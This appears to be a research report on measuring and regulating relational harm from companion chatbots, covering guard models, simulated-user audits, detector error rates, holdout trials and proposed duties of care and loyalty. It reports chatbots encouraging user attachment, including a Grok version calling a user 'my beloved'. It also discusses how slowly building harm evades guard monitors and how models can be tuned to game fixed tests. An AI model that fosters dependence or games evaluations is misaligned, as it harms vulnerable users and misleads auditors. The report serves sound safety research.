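HRGuard ends the conversation if a turn's score (r) reaches 5, if the running total (c) reaches 6 or if certain severe labels appear. If every turn scores 2, the total goes from 2 to 3.7, 5.1 and 6.4, so HRGuard ends the conversation at the fourth turn. If every turn scores 0.8, the total levels off at about 5.3 and stays there even after 2,000 turns. Letting earlier scores fade keeps HRGuard from ending long, harmless conversations, but it also means HRGuard misses harm that builds up slowly enough.

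Tan and colleagues tested HRGuard on 1,000 scripted five-turn dialogues. In half, the user wants to manipulate someone, and in the other half the user may be a victim and wants help. On four models, they compared it with three general guard models that judged each turn separately. Harmful help remained in 27% of dialogues with Llama Guard, 39% with Qwen3Guard and 40% with ShieldGemma, but in only 2% with the version of HRGuard that checks replies. On another model, that version made almost no difference.

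HRGuard's advantage probably comes mostly from its focus on manipulation in relationships, which the general guards weren't built to recognise. The running total contributed little, since HRGuard triggered about equally often whether it used only the current turn's score or only the total. It usually intervened around the second turn, and the scripts became harmful too quickly to test how well it detects harm that builds up slowly.

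The researchers also told HRGuard which users were the manipulators, which a real product wouldn't know. When they withheld this information on two models, HRGuard wrongly blocked 5% and 8% of the people asking for protection. A monitor for companion apps would face a similar difficulty with fiction. Nguyen and colleagues had to remove 41 transcripts by hand because the users were only acting out stories.

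### Simulated users

Testers can study longer conversations without reading anyone's private chats by having a second language model play the user. Outsiders can do this with any chatbot they can access, so the method suits independent audits.

In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a model play four characters, including a recently widowed retiree and a student whose roommate had moved out, in 800 conversations with eight chatbots. Each conversation began with an ordinary request and lasted up to 12 turns. Depending on the condition, the character increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it, handed decisions over to it, did all three or, in the control condition, did none of them. A judge model scored every chatbot reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment.

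When the character escalated in all three ways, six of the eight chatbots encouraged it significantly more than in the control condition. The two exceptions were both Anthropic models. Average scores across all conditions ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older version of Grok, and models from the same company tended to score alike regardless of size. Singh and colleagues infer that training choices matter more than scale, which would mean companies can fix the problem.

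A second judge model also scored every reply. The two judges ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order, but their scores led to different conclusions on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons between an escalating character and the control. The first judge gave a 0 to about half of all replies, while the second gave a 0 to only 9% and rated most of the rest neutral. An auditor could therefore use such a test to rank products, but if a law set a maximum score, whether a product complied would depend heavily on the choice of judge.

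In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) checked their judge's ratings against human ratings. They simulated 30 kinds of vulnerable user, such as someone with depression who wants to rely on the chatbot emotionally, in 810 conversations of up to 10 turns with nine chatbots. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on. Some conversations got steadily worse while others got worse and then recovered, a difference that an average score could hide.

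The software judge's scores correlated with individual clinicians' scores at 0.49, and the clinicians' scores correlated with one another's at 0.41. The judge was thus about as reliable as one more clinician, but clinicians agree only modestly on what counts as concerning.

These tests can measure relational harm if their scoring criteria include it. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses 20-turn conversations and scores a companion lower for displacing human connection and higher for encouraging it.

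### How closely simulated users match real ones

The best direct comparison of simulated and human users comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 simulated users the same tasks, such as changing a flight. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, people scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and rarely objected when the system made a mistake. More capable models did not reliably make better simulators.

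Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, found much the same when they compared simulated users with the real users in 1,000 conversations. The real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while six of the seven simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also said more about their relationships and plans. This seriously limits their use in measuring relational harm, because someone who is losing touch with friends may never mention them, and a talkative simulator makes the problem look easier to notice than it is.

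The match between simulated and real users is harder to judge when the users are vulnerable. Clinicians in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues rated 80% of the exchanges as broadly plausible or better. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another mental health test, questions how much such ratings mean, because clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, and people talk to chatbots differently. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real respondents, answer by answer, and found a deviation that doesn't show up in the distribution of total scores.

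An unrealistic simulator can still rank chatbots correctly. *SimAI* (2026), which simulates vulnerable users with models of how psychological symptoms interact, rated GPT-4o riskier than Claude Opus 4.5, as Nicholls and colleagues had with their fictional user. Simulations are much less reliable for estimating how often harm occurs among real users. The characters in *CoMPASS* had instructions to keep escalating even when the chatbot resisted, and many real people would have stopped.

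Critics can fairly object that tests of five, 12 or even 20 turns are too short to represent months of use. Singh and colleagues accept this and suspect that their test understates the problem. In one trial run of 36 turns, a version of Grok eventually called the user "my beloved" and supported the user's choice to live entirely for the chatbot. Longer simulations are feasible. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a test of chatbot memory, simulates three months of use with almost 2,000 sessions per character, or about 31,000 turns.

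But the main difficulty remains in longer simulations, because simulated users have no real relationships that a chatbot could harm. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) simulated students who consulted a chatbot for up to 50 days, while a second model updated numbers for each student's stress, sociability and dependence. The second model was given a label for the type of chatbot, which influenced its judgments, and the paper states that the numbers do not measure effects on people. Long simulations can show how a chatbot behaves in the fifth month of use, but researchers have to follow real users to learn how five months of use affects them.

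### Finding signs of reliance in real chats

Nguyen and colleagues built their tools from donated conversations with Replika and Character.AI. From earlier research, they drew up a list of 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, such as letting the chatbot judge one's feelings, claiming that nobody else can help, or becoming distressed after a conflict with it. They also listed 35 harms to the user, to a particular relationship or to the user's wider social life. Because the lists are separate, researchers can test whether a behaviour is associated with harm without assuming that it is.

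Three to five people coded each transcript, and a label counted only if most of them agreed. Thirteen of the 35 harms never appeared. Five transcripts contained 61% of the messages that showed a sign of overreliance, which is another reason to count users as well as messages.

The researchers then tested whether open models could find the 14 behaviours automatically. They built a separate detector for each behaviour and showed it up to five messages before and after the message being checked. This is possible when auditing past conversations but not when filtering live ones, because the later messages don't exist yet. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one detector met the standard they had set for finding real cases without too many false alarms.

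The two behaviours that no detector found were users saying they no longer need to talk to other people and users returning to the chatbot compulsively. These were also the rarest behaviours, with five examples and one respectively, so the result is weak evidence about whether detection is possible. But they are the two closest to withdrawal and emotional dependence. Compulsive use may also be easier to detect from when someone opens the app than from what they write, and a company can count late-night sessions without reading the messages.

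### Why most flags would be wrong

Nguyen and colleagues tested their detectors on sets with one true case for every four other messages. Real chats contain far fewer cases. For example, claims that the chatbot is uniquely able to meet the user's needs appeared in about one user message in 800. The researchers warn that their results don't show how often a flag would be right at such low rates.

The difference is large. Take a detector with 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of real cases, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 99% of everyone else. In a test set with one real case in five, 96% of its flags would be correct. Now suppose a company applies it to users and that 0.15% of them have the problem, the share that OpenAI estimates for heightened emotional attachment. The probability that a flagged user really has it is

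0.95 × 0.0015 / (0.95 × 0.0015 + 0.01 × 0.9985) ≈ 0.125

or one in eight. Among a million users, 1,500 have the problem and the detector finds 1,425 of them. It also flags 9,985 people who don't have it, because 1% of a very large group is still a large number. For even half the flags to be right, specificity would have to rise to about 99.86%.

How a company may reasonably respond to such a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the companion responds by asking users what they think before it gives advice, little is lost, even though seven in eight of those asked didn't need the question. Locking the account or calling a relative would be indefensible on this evidence. Nguyen and colleagues say that more intrusive responses should require stronger proof, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one.

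Running an independent, equally accurate test on the flagged users would raise the share of correct flags to about 93%, while still finding 90% of the real cases. But a second classifier that reads the same chats is likely to repeat the mistakes of the first. If someone jokingly calls the chatbot the love of their life, both may flag the joke as a real case. Asking the user a few questions, such as whether they have tried to cut down, would add a different kind of evidence.

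The same detector can be more useful for estimating how common a problem is, provided nobody reports the raw count. It would flag 1.14% of users in the example, almost eight times the true share. Analysts can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.15% again, but only if they know the specificity very precisely. If it is really 98.9% and they assume 99%, the estimate is 0.26%. A published prevalence figure means little unless the company also says how it measured its error rates. Ideally, people would review a random sample of unflagged users as well as flagged ones.

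Comparisons between groups are more robust. If a feature doubled the share of affected users from 0.15% to 0.30%, the flagged share would rise from 1.14% to 1.28%. With a million users in each group, that difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and the false alarms would largely cancel out because they occur in both groups. But they would not cancel out if the feature also changed how people write. A warmer companion might prompt more declarations of love from users who are not dependent, and the detector would flag some of them.

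### Holdout groups

A company that adds a feature, such as evening messages, can measure its effect by choosing at random who gets it. In a staged release, 5% of users might have the feature in the first week, 20% in the second and everyone after a month. This can reveal early problems, but the comparison ends when the last users receive the feature, so it cannot capture harm that takes months to develop. To measure such harm, the company can withhold the feature from a holdout group for longer, perhaps 1% of users for six months. The effect is the average well-being among users with the feature minus the average in the holdout group.

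To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a study needs about 15.7/d² people in each group. For an effect of 0.05 SD, which is smaller than most of those in the published trials, that is around 6,300 people. If one user in ten answers the survey, the company has to invite 63,000 per group. A large provider could easily do this, but a small app might be able to detect only larger effects.

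Laboratory tests can narrow down which features deserve this effort. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) ran AI agents with and without memory on the same series of emails and found that unsafe responses were more frequent with memory. Because the later emails also differed from the earlier ones, the researchers then asked the agents a fixed set of test questions after different amounts of history. A company that makes AI companions could do the same before extending its product's memory.

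Published trials show what the user surveys would have to look like. Guingrich and Graziano came close to a holdout design, with a control group, surveys over three weeks and another survey four weeks later. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of an AI well-being tool with students, loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among students with the tool. Without the control group, researchers would have credited the tool with the whole decline. Calm also increased in the trial while a combined score for positive emotions did not change, so a company should choose its main outcome before it sees the data.

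Harm is hardest to measure in people who stop using a chatbot. In the year-long study of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, 108 of the 439 people who returned for the second survey had stopped using chatbots. A company that surveys only its current users would miss those who quit, including anyone who left because the app was harming them, so the app would look safer than it is.

Suitable scales already exist for much of this. The UCLA Loneliness Scale measures how often people feel left out or lack company, and the Lubben Social Network Scale measures how many relatives and friends they see and can turn to. For dependence, Nguyen and colleagues cite the LLM-D12 scale, which separates relying on a chatbot for tasks from relying on it emotionally. They also note that there is no agreed threshold for how much emotional support from an AI is too much. A holdout experiment doesn't need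 a threshold because it only compares the groups with each other.

Li and colleagues note that looking at subgroups can reveal harm that an average hides, but can also mislead. A company that checks 20 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the feature does nothing. It should therefore name in advance the groups it is worried about, such as people who live alone, and report both the average and the share of users who got much worse.

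Holdouts raise fewer ethical problems than trials that would deliberately give children a suspect feature, because the company was going to release the feature anyway and the holdout group keeps the old version. But if the company already has good reason to think a feature is harmful, it shouldn't release it for the sake of an experiment. The company also needs to set a rule beforehand for stopping the experiment early.

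### Monitoring without a file on every user

Following people over time is surveillance, even when the purpose is to protect them. Companies usually hold the chats already, so the additional danger comes from using them to sort users. A list of lonely, attached users would be valuable to advertisers, blackmailers and the company's own sales team. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could use the same signals to increase engagement. Users who know they are monitored may also stop confiding in the companion, which would be a loss for someone with nobody else to talk to.

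Part of the answer is to score chats on the user's own device. Nguyen and colleagues ran their detectors on open models that they hosted themselves, so no outside company saw the donated chats. A phone would need a smaller model. It could show the user the result and send the company only a yes or no, deliberately reversed with a fixed probability such as 1/4. Nobody could then be sure whether any one answer was true, but analysts could still estimate the share of users whose true answer was yes.

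The deliberate errors make the estimate less precise. With a million users, they alone would leave a margin of about 0.17 percentage points either way, which is larger than the 0.15% the company wants to measure. With 100 million users, the margin would shrink to 0.017 points. On-device scoring with this much noise could therefore work for ChatGPT but not for a small companion app.

A small company could use sampled audits. An independent auditor might pick 10,000 accounts at random, ask for consent, score six months of use and delete the records afterwards, without examining anyone else's chats. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the sample would contain about 15 affected people, but the number could easily range from 8 to 23 by chance. The audit could therefore spot a widespread problem but not a small change in a rare one. The results could also be biased if people who refuse consent differ from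 those who agree.

Researchers who rely on donated chats have the same difficulty. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, but only 237 of them also donated their chat histories, which contained more than 460,000 messages. The researchers used the survey to adjust for differences between donors and non-donors. Donation lets people choose whether to share their chats, and researchers can link those chats to self-reported well-being, which they can't do with a company's logs alone. The kind of legal access that the DSA gives approved researchers could include people who would never volunteer, but it needs stricter safeguards because those people haven't consented.

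### When the measure becomes a target

When a score decides whether companies may sell their products, some will try to improve the score without reducing the harm it is meant to measure. If regulators counted messages in which users express dependence, a company could train its companion to change the subject whenever a user said "I need you". The count would fall, but users would be just as dependent. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that fixed sets of test prompts have the same weakness, because developers can tune a model to them, deliberately or not.

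Auditors can make their tests harder to manipulate by keeping some test characters secret and replacing them regularly. They can also compare measures that are difficult to manipulate at the same time. For example, a companion that has only learned to avoid certain phrases should do well on the text scores, but the holdout survey would still show its users seeing less of their friends.

A company could game surveys too, by asking people how they feel just after a conversation to catch the brief lift in mood that Kirk and colleagues found. An outside body should therefore set the questions, timing and sample, and should also contact former users. The company would still have to run the experiment, since only the company can randomly assign who gets a feature.

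## Duties of care and loyalty for chatbot providers

A company that runs a six-month holdout experiment may learn that its evening messages are making some users dependent. Few of the laws described so far would clearly require it to stop sending those messages to adults. Several proposals would change this by giving providers a general duty towards their users.

### An open-ended duty of care

Fraser and colleagues sort the existing rules for companion chatbots into three groups. "Locks and blocks" keep out some users, usually children, and stop certain replies. Relational measures address how the user and the chatbot interact over time, for instance by moving a distressed user to a less emotional model. Accountability measures, such as complaints procedures and annual reports, let outsiders check what the company does. No regime they studied combines all three well. Australia's code is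 strong on blocking and accountability. The best relational measures are OpenAI's own, and nobody can enforce them.

Fraser and colleagues would find even a combination of these measures insufficient, because each targets a risk that someone has already identified. They see the provider's power over its users as the underlying problem. The company keeps the revenue from long, affectionate conversations, while users, families and public services deal with the consequences when these go wrong, much as a factory's neighbours live with its smoke. In many areas of law, people who benefit from others' reliance owe them duties in return. Fraser and colleagues therefore propose a general duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. Specific rules would remain, but following them would not prove that a provider had met the duty.

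This proposal combines two duties that lawyers usually treat separately. Preventing foreseeable harm is a duty of care, which concerns how carefully the company acts, while acting in users' best interests is closer to a duty of loyalty, which concerns whom it acts for.

On an ordinary day, a duty of care would apply when a product team proposes something like evening messages. The team would have to ask who might be hurt, test for it, choose a safer version if one is available at reasonable cost, and keep checking after the launch. American judges often explain reasonable cost with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, leaving out the precaution is negligent when

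B < P × L

Suppose evening messages make 400 of an app's 200,000 users dependent, so P is 0.002, and each case costs €10,000. The expected harm is €20 per user, or €4 million in total. If the company could prevent this harm by sending the messages only to people who ask for them, at a cost of €1 million in lost subscriptions and comfort, a reasonable company would make that change. The calculation resembles the one for a defective design, but a regulator could apply it before anyone was injured.

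### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, developed the best-known duty of loyalty for online companies in the 2010s. The law treats doctors and lawyers as fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own, because they learn their clients' secrets and clients can't easily check what happens to that information. Balkin argued that online companies hold a similar position and should be "information fiduciaries", with lighter duties than a doctor's. They could still make money from personal data, but they couldn't use it to manipulate or betray the people who had trusted them with it. He also hoped the fiduciary label would help privacy rules survive free speech challenges, since American law can stop a doctor from selling patients' secrets without treating this as censorship.

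Companion chatbots fit this theory better than search engines do, because they invite people to confide in them. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that whether fiduciary duties apply should depend on how the company designs and markets the system, how the system presents itself and how users rely on it. The chatbot's words can therefore help to create the duty. If a companion keeps telling a user "you can trust me with anything", its provider might owe that duty even if the terms of use describe the app as entertainment. Erickson (2026) proposes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that fiduciary duty also serve as a design principle, so that engineers and courts would apply the same standard.

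Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, recommend a duty of loyalty because they doubt that disclosure is enough. They add that disclosure can backfire, since socially anxious people in particular may confide more when they know they are talking to a machine. Their duty would require providers to keep users safe, detect emergencies, respond appropriately and prevent harmful dependence. Most of these are duties of care. Fraser and colleagues describe another argument by the same two scholars that does concern loyalty, namely that users' vulnerability gives them a legitimate expectation that the provider will act in their best interests.

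A duty of loyalty would limit the reasons a product team could accept for a design choice. If a test showed that evening messages raised renewals by 5%, that result alone couldn't justify sending them. The team would need grounds to believe that users who understood the purpose of the messages would still want them. It couldn't use what someone had said about a bereavement to time an offer for a premium subscription. If a user said they wanted to use the companion less, it would have to help them do so.

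In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen replied to Balkin that a company can't be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders. Their main example was Facebook, which made money by holding people's attention and selling it to advertisers. A doctor's interests can also conflict with a patient's, but medicine doesn't depend on that conflict the way Facebook's business did. Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary label would make such companies look trustworthy and distract legislators from stronger measures, such as limits on their size or business model.

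Balkin answered that the duty to shareholders doesn't allow directors to break the law. If a statute requires loyalty to users, directors must seek profit within its limits, as they do under safety and labour law. This answers the legal objection, but a provider that earns more when users find it hard to leave would still have to judge repeatedly whether it was acting for them or for itself. Outsiders would rarely see how it decided. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance a public purpose with shareholders' returns, but only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

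Narrower rules could remove some of the conflict. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) proposes a model law that bans the use of chat logs to target advertising. It also bars providers from inferring a user's feelings or vulnerabilities beyond what the user has requested, except for safety. Providers would have less to gain from knowing who is lonely, and inspectors could check compliance without establishing anyone's motives.

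### Replika under both duties

A company can satisfy one of the two duties while breaching the other. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) describes Replika before February 2023, when it charged $19.99 a month for relationship features and encouraged frequent use with experience points, levels and daily prompts. About half of its users had made their companion a romantic partner.

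If the company had tested the points and prompts properly and found that they only increased time in the app, without causing dependence or other harm, it would have met its duty of care. It could still have breached a duty of loyalty if it added these features to sell subscriptions and if users who understood this would have preferred an app without them.

The results are reversed when the company removes erotic role-play without notice. The company probably failed to take reasonable care, because grief was foreseeable in a product that encouraged attachment, and warning users would have been easy. Posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts on Replika's Reddit forum after the removal. Disloyalty is harder to show, because the company gave up something people were paying for, after an order from a regulator concerned about children, and didn't obviously put its own profit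 first. A strict duty of loyalty might also require candour, in which case the failure to give notice would breach both duties. If it doesn't, a legislature that adopted only a duty of care would allow the points, and one that adopted only a duty of loyalty might allow the sudden removal.

### Assessing attachment before release

Pasandi and Pasandi propose a more specific procedure as part of RELATE, a framework that addresses whether an AI system can deserve moral consideration when nobody can tell if it is conscious. They answer that obligations can come from the relationship itself. A regulator could use the procedure without accepting that answer, because the user's welfare is reason enough to do so.

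Before release, the developer would write a relational impact assessment, modelled on the environmental assessments that precede major construction projects. It would record whether the product has persistent memory, a stable persona, emotional mirroring, human-like features or rewards for frequent use, and whether its likely users include children or isolated people. The developer would then assign the product to one of four tiers.

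| Tier | Main obligations |
|---|---|
| 0: tool use | Ordinary product safety, consumer protection and privacy law |
| 1: instrumental relation | Tell users that the system adapts to them, and let them control this |
| 2: affective relation | Disclose emotional features, restrict design that maximises attachment, and monitor for dependence |
| 3: deep bond | Meet the tier 2 duties, plan for personality changes, limit the removal of relationship features, and provide clinical oversight and extra protection for vulnerable users |

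Pasandi and Pasandi place Replika in tier 3. Its maker would have to watch routinely for users who chat more and more often, see less of other people or become distressed when the service is down. It couldn't change a companion's personality until it had a plan to help users through the change.

Pasandi and Pasandi say that an assessment at the design stage would have revealed where Replika was heading. This is plausible for attachment, since the company was advertising Replika as a friend. But a list of features can't show how many users will be harmed, and Pasandi and Pasandi acknowledge that nobody has yet validated an instrument for assigning the tiers and that the line between tiers 1 and 2 is unclear.

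General assistants are harder to classify, because ChatGPT is a tool for some people and a close companion for others. Placing it in tier 3 would impose clinical oversight on a product that many people use to write emails, while placing it in tier 1 would neglect those who depend on it. OpenAI could assign a tier to each user, but only by monitoring everyone. Companies would also have an incentive to choose a low tier. *AI Systems that Perform Intimacy Need New Governance Frameworks* (Hayes, 2026) calls for public oversight bodies that can evaluate chatbots before they cause harm. Such a body could check the companies' classifications.

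### Human help and planned endings

Tech Policy Press' *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety* includes human crisis resources and ways to escalate a case in its version of a duty of care. It also recognises the tension between helping someone and monitoring private conversations. A provider with this duty would need trained people on every shift. If ChatGPT has a million suicide-related conversations a week and each takes ten minutes to review, OpenAI would need about 4,200 full-time reviewers, or about 420 to review only the most serious tenth. OpenAI could afford the smaller team, but strangers would still be reading what tens of thousands of people a week had written in crisis.

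OpenAI already does some of this voluntarily. Fraser and colleagues describe systems that move severely distressed users to less emotive models and can alert parents when a child is in acute distress. They also describe a proposal to involve emergency services if the parents can't intervene. They consider these the most sophisticated relational measures so far, because the measures direct the user towards someone or something safer. OpenAI says the hard part is detecting distress reliably and automating the right response.

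A provider should also plan for the end of a companion. Knox and colleagues name two related dangers: the company may discontinue the product, and the relationship otherwise has no natural endpoint. *AI Companions and Family Law* describes family law as a promising guide to these relationships, and much of that law concerns what people owe each other when they separate. A duty of continuity would require little on most days, but before a major change, Pasandi and Pasandi would have the provider give notice, explain the change, allow time to adjust and offer access to human mental health support.

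The duty would need an exception for urgent danger, since a company that finds its companion chatbot encouraging self-harm shouldn't wait three months to stop it. Replika could perhaps have blocked sexual content at once for anyone who hadn't proved their age, and given verified adults notice of any wider change. The duty would also need funding that survives the provider's bankruptcy, such as the insurance Knox and colleagues suggest.

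### Bills in Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and deployers and to require safety evaluations with public results. Nonnecke, who works for the same advocacy group, argues in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (2026) that lawsuits provide remedies only after harm, whereas safety laws for cars and consumer products aim to prevent it.

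The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act would give social media platforms a duty of care to prevent harms to minors that include compulsive use, depression and anxiety, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). The House version would instead require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against violent threats, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception. A moderator can often recognise the harms on the House's list in a single message, but not compulsive use, so the difference in wording is also a disagreement about whether the law should cover cumulative harm.

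The House passed its version of the Kids Online Safety Act in June 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the Senate version on 5 August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). For chatbots, the Senate package would require privacy safeguards and "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). A separate proposal by Senator Marsha Blackburn, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, includes a duty of care for chatbots themselves, according to Nonnecke. Another Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*).

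The Addictive Design Act, a House bill from July, relies more on named features. According to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026), these include typing bubbles, avatars, memory of earlier chats and conversations longer than two hours. Companies that offered such features to minors could pay up to $5,000 for each child affected. Providers would know what to remove, but they could remove every listed feature and still train their companions to flatter. The bill might do more about slow harms through its research programme, because companies would have to give data to researchers with grants under it or risk penalties of up to $10 million.

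A "duty of care" for AI companies may have nothing to do with relationships. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting one for developers of the most advanced models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That duty concerned catastrophic risks, such as biological or nuclear threats, so a company could meet it in full even if its chatbot isolated thousands of people.

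### What voluntary measures leave open

OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour, covers some relational harm. Fraser and colleagues report that in the December 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, also said that ChatGPT would act like a friend if users wanted it to, "not because we are usage-maxxing". A duty of loyalty would make this promise about motive enforceable. Without one, OpenAI can abandon the promise at any time, and outsiders have little way of knowing if it does.

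Other companies' records give further reason for doubt. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites leaked documents showing that Meta trained chatbots to message users first in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention". The *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, on the website of Virginia's Division of Legislative Services, concludes that social media companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective.

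In October 2026, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that OpenAI could probably have caught this failure under a duty of care with compulsory risk assessments. That seems right, but a good test of the chatbot's replies might also have caught it. The example is therefore stronger evidence that companies need enforceable obligations than that the obligations must be open-ended.

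### Vagueness, adult choice and lost support

An industry source told Roll Call that companies are more familiar with the House bill's "reasonable" standard than with a duty of care. Nonnecke replies that a duty of care is itself a standard of reasonableness, and that courts would probably expect less of a start-up than of a large company. This is only partly convincing for relational harm, because courts have long experience judging whether drivers took reasonable care but almost no experience judging companion chatbot providers.

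The model bill by Winters and colleagues shows how hard it is to define dependence. It defines people as emotionally dependent if they rely on a chatbot as a primary source of emotional support or social connection, and it treats distress at the prospect of losing the chatbot as a sign of dependence. The widower could meet this definition even though he sleeps well, works and sees his daughter. The bill's separate definition of compulsive use requires a significant effect on activities such as sleeping, working or socialising. A duty that applied only when a user showed both reliance and impairment would be clearer, and it would not cover the widower.

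Under the model bill, providers would have to assess these risks for everyone but disable risky features only for minors. A duty to act in adults' "best interests" could go much further if a provider took it as a reason to ration conversations that its customers value. Loyalty needn't be so paternalistic. A solicitor who thinks a client is making a mistake says so and then usually follows the client's instructions. Similarly, a loyal provider could tell the widower that his use had doubled, offer him a limit and accept his answer. It would owe more to a user who had already asked for help cutting down, because that user would want the limit.

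Companies may also respond to new duties by withdrawing useful support. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends targeted safeguards and parental controls that don't cut children off from beneficial tools. Critics of the Senate bill told Roll Call that platforms might remove large amounts of lawful speech.

Suppose a companion chatbot does €20 million of harm a year to 2,000 users and gives the other 198,000 comfort worth €200 each, or about €40 million. Withdrawing it would do more harm than good. But a provider that earns €15 million from the chatbot and fears having to pay for all the harm would withdraw it anyway. In theory, a duty of care avoids this because a provider that has taken reasonable precautions owes nothing. But the provider can't be sure what a court will consider reasonable, so it is more likely to withdraw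 the chatbot if the duty is vaguer. Legislators could reduce this danger by stating that the loss of support is itself a harm, so that the provider would have to justify cutting someone off as well as keeping them talking.

### How Britain's duty became a set of rules

The British government proposed a broad duty of care for online platforms in 2019. Fraser and colleagues argue that companies' wish for certainty turned it into "risk regulation by another name", with fairly specific rules that protect those who follow them. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a provider that adopts the measures in the regulator Ofcom's codes of practice counts as having met the corresponding duties. Its staff therefore have more reason to check that they have adopted each measure than to find out whether users are better off.

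British ministers dropped proposed duties on legal but harmful material for adults in 2022, after objections about free speech. An affectionate companion chatbot that slowly isolates an adult would raise the same difficulty, because everything it says is lawful. If legislators elsewhere narrow a duty of care under similar pressure, protections for adults against relational harms may be among the first they remove.

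Fraser and colleagues would let regulators and industry write guidance together but would not accept a completed checklist as proof of compliance. That keeps the duty open-ended but brings back the uncertainty that makes companies ask for a list. As a compromise, a provider that follows the code could be presumed to have acted reasonably, unless a regulator or user rebuts this with evidence of what happened to its users. A provider could then follow every measure and still be in breach if it ignored a holdout survey showing that people who received evening messages were losing touch with their friends. The code would have to require large providers to run such surveys, because otherwise their safest course would be to avoid collecting this evidence.
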